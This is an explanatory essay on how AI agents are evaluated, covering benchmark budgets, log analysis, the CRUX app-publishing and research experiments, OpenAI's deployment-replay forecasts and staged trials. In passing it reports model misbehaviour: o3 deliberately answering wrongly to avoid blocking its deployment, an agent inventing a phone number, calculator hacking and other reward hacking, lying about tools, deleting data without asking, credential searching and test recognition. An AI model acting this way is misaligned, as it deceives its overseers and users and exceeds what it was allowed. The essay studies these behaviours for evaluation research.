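The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because some budgets grew far more than others. TerminalBench's gain looks negligible, but its budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Budgets therefore explain only some of the low scores. The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, where all ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

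McFadyen and colleagues also scored generously, counting a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. A coding agent can often get such feedback by running its code, but an agent used for medical advice can't find out straight away that its answer was wrong.

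Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A benchmark that keeps the same small budget for years may therefore miss part of the progress between generations. But many deployers will use a smaller budget per task than the benchmark allowed, and for them a large-budget score overstates the performance they will get.

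### Reading the logs

An evaluator can often find out why a run failed by reading its log, which records the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, any errors, and the final grade. The evaluator can then ask whether the run would have succeeded with a change to something other than the model and, if so, make that change and run the task again.

Kirgis and colleagues' log-analysis paper collects cases in which the scaffold or the grader lowered agents' scores. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, read logs from a cybersecurity test, noticed that the scaffold lacked some Python packages, and raised performance by 10% by installing them. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that better scaffolds improved leading models' results on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a METR benchmark, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench,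 which asks agents to reproduce published results from the original code and data, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

Some models fail because they don't try. AISI found that it had underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because some refused outright and others quietly stopped working on the task. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers to science questions on purpose, because it had reasoned that good results might stop its developers from deploying it. Evaluators can find both problems in the logs, but refusals still matter to a deployer who needs the agent to do the work.

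Errors are harder to interpret when the agent is partly responsible for them. In many evaluations, mistakes with tools occur in more than half of the failed tasks. An agent that keeps misusing a working tool lacks a skill, rather than facing an obstacle such as a missing tool. The frequency of these mistakes also doesn't show that they caused the failures, since hard tasks may produce both more tool errors and more failures. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to compare how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs, and to claim that it caused the failures only after testing this with an experiment.

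They tried their method on the airline tasks of τ-bench, using logs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, because an agent that follows the airline's policy correctly will fail if the answer key contradicts it. They then wrote a rubric, had two language models apply it to the logs, and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. The expected answer broke the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in eight. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

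Those two averages imply a pass^5 of less than 2% on the faulty tasks, so the benchmark considerably understated what agents could do. The search may have exaggerated the effect somewhat, because reviewers who start with failures are less likely to notice a faulty task that agents pass. The rubric also needed human supervision, because the two language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including many that the human reviewers thought were sound. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other on some tasks. A separate review by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50.

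Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Failing a CAPTCHA has no bearing on how well an agent can plan a trip. But if a travel company's agent must book on sites with CAPTCHAs, the company will lose those bookings unless a person is there to help, so a benchmark used to predict the agent's performance there should count them as failures.

### Open-world evaluations and the first CRUX experiment

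To find out the most an agent can do, evaluators need long tasks, large budgets and people who can clear obstacles. They can't afford this for hundreds of tasks. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a large sample is necessary only for estimating average performance, and that one or a few carefully observed runs can show what is possible. They define open-world evaluations by five dimensions, which the table applies to their first experiment.

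| Dimension | Typical open-world evaluation | First CRUX experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Uses live services or deals with real users | Apple's App Store and its reviewers |
| Complexity and duration | Takes a person days or weeks, over many dependent steps | A simple app, but a submission process that often takes several days |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One |
| Human intervention | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability in question | Five interventions |
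| Method of judging | Close reading of logs | Whether the app appeared in the store, the number of interventions, and the logs |

The classification depends on several dimensions together. The compiler project counts as an open-world evaluation even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by studying it closely.

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a programme for running such evaluations. It began with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, and Princeton University describes a plan for new experiments every one to two months. The first experiment tested whether an agent could build and publish a simple iOS app. The programming was meant to be easy, and Kapoor and colleagues were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing, such as security certificates, a privacy policy at a public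 address, Apple's compliance forms and correspondence with its reviewers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. The team told the agent it was being evaluated, since knowing about a test can't give an agent an ability it lacks. Preparation took about eight hours of work and $50, and two dry runs exposed faults in the set-up before the main attempt.

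In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, and four of those had nothing to do with the agent's ability. For example, Apple doesn't allow programs to approve two-factor login requests, and someone had to restart the scaffold after it crashed. The fifth was avoidable, because the team had already given the agent the login details it had lost track of. After a team member suggested using them again, the agent found a saved access key and went back to monitoring the review.

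The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had asked for help when it couldn't find the login details. The team had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its screenshot in the store had obvious formatting errors.

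An automated benchmark with no human help would probably have recorded a failure at the two-factor request. A benchmark that checked only whether the app reached the store would have recorded a success and missed the phone number and the broken switch. The same run can therefore lead one benchmark to understate what an agent can do and another to overstate it.

### Two research projects that the agents failed

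The app project had a clear endpoint in Apple's decision. Much of the same team then tested agents on open-ended research, which has no such endpoint. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the original papers are unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

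One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data has become less accurate in use. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens and a separate budget for GPU experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

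Both agents left more than half of their token budget unspent, so a small budget doesn't explain these failures. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents regularly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better idea.

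A weak scaffold is a more plausible explanation. OpenClaw had a bug that forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other agent five times, and with each restart the agent lost some of what it had learned. The number of restarts made no visible difference to the quality of the papers. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the project on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found better data, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. A larger budget might have helped in that run.

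There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. In early trials, the same Opus model produced much worse papers with its extended reasoning switched off, so efforts to get the best from a model did help somewhat. The team plans to repeat the work with newer models and more papers.

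The apps and the research papers were judged by very different standards, so the results don't show that agents can do engineering but not research. Apple's reviewers passed an app with a switch that didn't work, whereas experts judged the papers against the best work in their field. A demanding app designer might have rejected the breathing app too. Still, the failed projects count against the stronger form of the claim that benchmarks understate agents, which holds that a capable model lacks only money and a working scaffold. These agents had money, tools and accurate criticism, but used them poorly.

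### What one success can show

The published app shows that an agent can get through Apple's process, but it is weak evidence of how often one would. An agent with only a 5% chance of success could still succeed on its first attempt. The two dry runs add little because they stopped before submission. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so nobody knows how the agent would have handled a rejection. If the experimenters tend to choose tasks with a clear ending, such as publishing an app, a series of successes may overstate how well agents do at work in general.

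Human help makes it harder to decide how much of a result to credit to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which their co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos and others asked coding agents to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to act as a general-purpose computer. Without human guidance, both agents tested produced solutions that gamed the objective. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it. Reporting this simply as something Claude Code can do would be misleading. Even in the app experiment, someone had to decide that the scaffold's crash was not the agent's fault, and the agent would have stalled at a company with no one to restart the scaffold.

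Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this. They use open-world evaluations as an early warning, since what an agent can do today with favourable conditions and some help may soon become routine. They don't use them to rank agents or estimate reliability. For some purposes a low success rate is enough. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. At $25 an attempt, a spammer whose agent succeeded one time in ten would pay about $250 per published app, leaving aside set-up and the cost of waiting for Apple. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for agents submitting apps in large numbers.

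They also recommend reporting success relative to effort, for example as success rate per dollar or pass@k for a large $k$. This would answer much of the objection about single runs, but it requires repeating the task, and the high cost of open-world evaluations discourages that. Their other recommendations are cheaper. Evaluators should record when and why people intervened, publish the logs, and state the full cost, which would let outsiders judge whether an intervention was minor.

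### How both views can be true

In a hypothetical example, an agent scores 50% on a benchmark that allows it $5 a task. At a company with untidy records, it completes 35% of similar tasks on the same budget. With $500 a task and an engineer to clear obstacles, it completes 80%. The benchmark therefore overstates the agent's success rate at the company by 15 percentage points, while understating what the agent can do by 30.

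Faulty tasks in τ-bench also hid much of the agents' competence, as the log-analysis paper showed. But the same logs showed a weakness that was not visible in the pass^5 scores. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for something that the airline's policy forbids, and counted how often each agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. If an airline's customers learned to argue, GPT-4 Turbo would perform much worse than the airline would expect from its score.

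The two sides still disagree about how quickly ordinary deployments will catch up with the best results. Once someone has read the logs, a deployer can remove obstacles such as a missing package, a short time limit or a form that only a person may sign. Deployments held back by these obstacles may soon match the best results. An agent's poor judgement about which experiment to run is much harder for a deployer to fix. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a wide range of budgets, which would help with the first kind of obstacle. A company could look up the score at the price it intends to pay, while a security agency could look at the top of the range. The company would still have to allow for its own untidy records.

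## The case for predicting deployment by replaying real usage

Benchmark designers have to guess what people will ask an agent to do, but a developer whose product is already in use has records of real requests. Advocates of replay run the next model on these requests to forecast how often it will misbehave, and the developer can check the forecast after release.

In the most detailed test of this idea, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried it on four releases of the GPT-5 series. They argue that ordinary safety tests cover too few situations, that models can often tell they are being tested, and that testers often pick prompts because they are likely to make a model fail. A model that fails on 5% of prompts picked to cause failures might fail ordinary users once in a thousand conversations or once in a million.

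Most of the arguments about benchmarks so far have been about whether an agent completes its task. Williams and colleagues instead forecast how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as inventing the result of a search. OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes their method as a way to estimate any property of a deployed model.

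### The five steps

Call the model now in use $Y$ and the unreleased one $X$.

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with $Y$. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. $X$ writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
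4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with $X$ and compares the results. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast was.

Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of conversation openings from $Y$'s users, $h$ one such opening, and $g_c$ a grader that returns 1 if a response shows misbehaviour of type $c$. The forecast is

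$$r_c(X\to Y)=\Pr_{h\sim D_Y}\big[\,g_c(h,X(h))=1\,\big],$$

and it stands in for $r_c(X)$, the rate when $X$ is in use. The arrow runs from the model that writes the response to the model whose users supplied the opening, so $r(5.4\to5.2)$ is the rate for GPT-5.4 on openings from GPT-5.2's users.

Williams and colleagues usually measure the error of a forecast $\hat r$ as the factor by which it differs from the real rate $r$, $\max(\hat r/r,\ r/\hat r)$. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. To avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases, they estimate a rate from $K$ cases in $N$ responses as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$.

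Each replay covers only one response, so it doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. It also requires a simulated user, which may not behave like a real one.

The comparison in the fifth step tests the forecast but not the graders. If a grader overlooks half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though the predicted and measured rates are both half the true rate. For several categories, the graders also rely on the model's reasoning, which becomes less informative if the model learns to leave things out of it.

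### Results from four releases

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, API use, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

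They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and was available only for nine categories of disallowed content. The second assumed each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

Among the nine categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the right direction for 12 of these (92%) and challenging prompts for seven (54%). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that replay predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the large changes. Of all 27 changes, replay was right on 20 and challenging prompts on 16. Three of the challenging prompts' failures on large changes were ties in one category, extremism, where no model had produced a bad response, so the prompts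 predicted no direction. Without extremism, replay was right on nine of ten large changes and challenging prompts on seven, a much smaller advantage. Across all the tracked categories, including those that challenging prompts don't cover, replay was right on 84% of the large changes.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting what will change. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change.

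| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows replay working well. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. A developer who had that forecast before release could have tried to fix the problem or warned users. But the forecasts in the last two rows would have misled the same developer. They implied that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become much rarer, and both became more common.

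For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored a forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the $K$ cases that they found in $N$ responses:

$$-\tfrac1N\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average ($p=0.66$ in a one-sided test), so the results did not support the main hypothesis. Its largest gain, on lying about tools, and its largest loss, on fabricated facts, almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

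Replay had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern makes sense for a method meant to detect change, because a no-change forecast is hard to beat when rates change little. However, a developer can't know before release which categories will change substantially.

The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. These later forecasts did better than challenging prompts at estimating rates ($p=0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts' estimates worse than they should have been. The correction weakened the result to $p=0.047$, and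 because it came after the outcomes were known, the team doesn't count the result as a confirmed prediction. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the model's release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues treat this behavior as a form of reward hacking.

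The best evidence for replay comes from an audit of a simulated release of GPT-5.1. The audit found a new habit in the model, even though the openings came from conversations with a model that didn't have it, so OpenAI could have known about the habit before release. A hand-written test would have caught it only if someone had thought to look for it. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common habit, so it shows little about how many others an audit would miss. Replay also had its worst failure on this habit, underestimating its frequency in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

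To find out why, the team ran another replay after release, with GPT-5.4 responding to openings from its own users. This splits the error into two parts:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{conversation openings}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

In the first fraction, only the openings differ, so it measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. In the second, the model and the source of the openings are the same, but the replay environment differs. These two effects are close to a benchmark's coverage and fidelity errors, except that they multiply instead of adding. Like those errors, they can cancel out.

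The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. They regard this as good news because improving software is easier than predicting what users will ask next.

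That optimism depends on users behaving much as they did before. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and had similar capabilities. If a new model could manage someone's bank account, people would start asking it to, and no old conversation would contain those requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well replay would predict deployment after such a jump in capability.

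In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. The median forecast error that OpenAI reports, a factor of 1.5, may therefore be about as low as anyone can expect. The team drew its conversation openings from a long period and now thinks that the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

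A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, reports that this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It also reports no calculator hacking in the simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the earlier estimate for this behaviour was off by a factor of 21, that zero needs checking against real use before anyone relies on it.

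### Why agents are harder to replay

A chat model's response depends mostly on the conversation, which the developer has saved. A coding agent's next action may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls and on things outside the conversation, such as project files, a colleague's latest changes, or whether a server was down. Much of this has changed by the time of the replay, and often nobody can reconstruct it exactly. Giving the new model access to the live systems would be worse, because it might delete data or leak passwords that the test was meant to protect.

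Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including the original error messages. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
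- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project in a closed container, where it can execute commands that don't need a network.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These show what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

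The simulator was tested on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with the full state of the code recorded for each. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the original run and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

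This is a large improvement, but a simulation that fools a judge may still get the rate of misbehaviour wrong. The judge, GPT-5.4, also simulated the tools, and a model may be poor at noticing flaws in its own imitations. In the tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, that newer model was the judge, and simulated runs won 42% of the comparisons. They may have lost some because the judge noticed differences between the two agents rather than between the real and simulated tools.

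The record of the original run helps the simulator most when the new agent does what the old one did. It helps less when the new agent tries something new, such as logging in to a service that the old agent never touched, even though new behaviour is what the developer most wants to see.

### Agent forecasts checked against real use

The GPT-5.4 results in the table above are for ChatGPT. OpenAI has published much less evidence about forecasts for coding agents, and all of it comes from use by its own employees.

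| Agent | Result of the replay | Comparison with real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Replayed on its own past tasks | Misbehaviour rates matched the real ones, roughly within the error bars |
| GPT-5.5 | More misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories | None in the July paper or the GPT-5.6 card's section on coding agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 | Monitoring of employees' use showed a similar increase |
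| GPT-6 Astra | 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol | None in the card's section on replay |

The GPT-5.4 comparison used the same model on both sides, so it tests the simulator but not a forecast about a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only new agent in the table whose forecast OpenAI compared with real use. Here "severe" means actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI says the increases in real use were "of similar magnitude" but gives no figures for this comparison. Some of the openings came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on an older model.

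The July card does not include the missing check on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT either, because OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since making those forecasts that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Such changes weaken the method's main advantage, which is that anyone can check a forecast later. Improving the software makes new forecasts better but also makes earlier ones harder to verify. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old version running until the results are in.

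OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the newest forecast. On 54,218 past Codex tasks, the monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, or 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, and it showed more signs of recognising a test. OpenAI describes these results as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety among its customers, who use the agents for different work.

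### Failures too rare to appear

Replay can find only failures that occur in the sample. Suppose that a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations and the developer replays one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The developer would therefore miss it about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations. Even then, the audit would have to detect a single bad response among 30 million.

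If a million replays contain no case of the failure, the developer can still be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three per million. But that limit is 30 times the rate in this example, and a popular service may handle enough conversations for the failure to occur every day. OpenAI says that in its own experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

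Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that involve administrator passwords, a filter can pick these out, and the failure rate among them is one in 100,000. A million replays drawn only from this group would contain about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 10,000. Because the group makes up 1% of all conversations, the developer divides the measured rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate, which is one in 10 million.

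This works only if someone knows where to look, so it brings back some of the guesswork that replay was meant to remove. It also doesn't help with situations missing from the records. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on unusually difficult hacking exercises, and a sample of employees' everyday coding tasks may contain nothing like that. Williams and colleagues accept that developers still need red-teaming and other tests for rare, serious failures.

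### Replay without private logs

The best data for replay are private conversations, which only the developer has. To test how well outsiders could do, OpenAI's researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each respond to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehavior rates they predicted from these responses differed from real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but it is a weak basis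 for choosing between two similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. However, prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

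Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow rival companies' models to be compared on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked those 11 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.973). This may be because everyday requests reveal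 a model's tendency towards serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer the more cautious explanation that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An outsider can make a forecast but can't check it, because the rates after release come from private conversations. OpenAI filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry, so anyone can see what it predicted, but readers have to trust OpenAI's own count of what happened. An independent auditor could repeat that count with access to a sample of the real conversations, but users' privacy rules out giving a developer's rivals the same access.

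A company that already uses an agent is better placed than most outsiders to predict how a new model will behave, because it has logs of real usage. When its supplier offers a new model, the company could replay last month's requests, grade the responses by its own standards, and compare this forecast with what happens after the switch. The requests would come from its own customers and refer to its own untidy records. To replay requests that change those records, such as issuing a refund, it would need a tool simulator or a copy of its systems.

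## The case for staged trials with real users

A replay stops after one response, so it can't show how a customer reacts, whether a supplier delivers on time, or who pays for a mistake. Advocates of staged trials argue that some failures appear only when an agent deals with real people, money and institutions. Anthropic writes in *Project Vend* (2025), its report on an office shop that a Claude model ran, that simulations "only get you so far" in forecasting what agents will do.

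An agent running a café in Stockholm had trouble because many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that software can't hold. As a result, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), the agent signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of finding the cheapest supplier. A benchmark author could easily add BankID to a simulated café, but would first have to learn that it matters.

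### How a staged trial works

A staged trial lets an agent into real work a little at a time. Suppose that a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. (The figures in this example are invented.) The trial could have four stages:

1. In shadow running, the agent reads each live request and records what it would do, while an employee handles the request as usual. Someone else then reviews the cases where the two disagree, since the employee may be the one who is wrong.
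2. The agent proposes each refund, and an employee approves, changes or rejects it before any money moves.
3. The agent acts alone for 2% of customers, chosen at random, with a limit of $50 per refund and an employee on call.
4. The retailer raises the percentage and the limit in steps. Employees continue to handle all requests from another random group of customers, for comparison.

Shadow running is safe, but the agent never sees how a customer responds to its decision, so the retailer learns little about long conversations. In the approval stage, employees' corrections can hide the agent's errors. If 40 of the agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong and employees catch 30 of them, 1% of refunds go wrong, compared with 4% without the employees. The retailer therefore has to count the rejected proposals as well as the mistakes that reach customers. It can also plant some wrong proposals to check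 whether employees still read what they approve.

Before the trial starts, the retailer should decide what to measure and when to stop the trial. It might measure the share of refunds that an auditor still considers correct after 30 days, the staff time per request, and the number of complaints. One serious event, such as showing a customer someone else's address, should stop the trial at once. For ordinary errors, the retailer can set a maximum rate. If it sets these rules later, a team that has spent months on the agent will be tempted to treat each incident as an exception. A retailer that checks the results every day also needs a bound that allows for repeated checks, like the one from Li and colleagues.

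The incident log records what happened, which version of the agent was running, who noticed, and what they did. It should include the mistakes that employees quietly fixed. If the retailer changes the model or its instructions, the trial should go back at least one stage, because the earlier results came from a different agent.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

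$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, with 100,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
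| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the retailer would need about 470 runs instead of 300 to lower it to 1%.

Runs in a trial are rarely independent. If 30 customers make ten requests each, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs give only as much information as $300/(1+9\times0.2)\approx107$ independent ones. The upper bound is then closer to 2.8%.

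Small businesses also take a long time to produce enough runs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Even at ten a day, 3,000 sales would take 300 days, and by then Andon Labs, the start-up behind the café, would probably have switched to a newer model. A trial like this can reveal common problems and surprises, but it can't show that serious failures are rare.

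### Project Vend

Project Vend began in 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, set it up with Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Customers paid real money, but the supply side was partly simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

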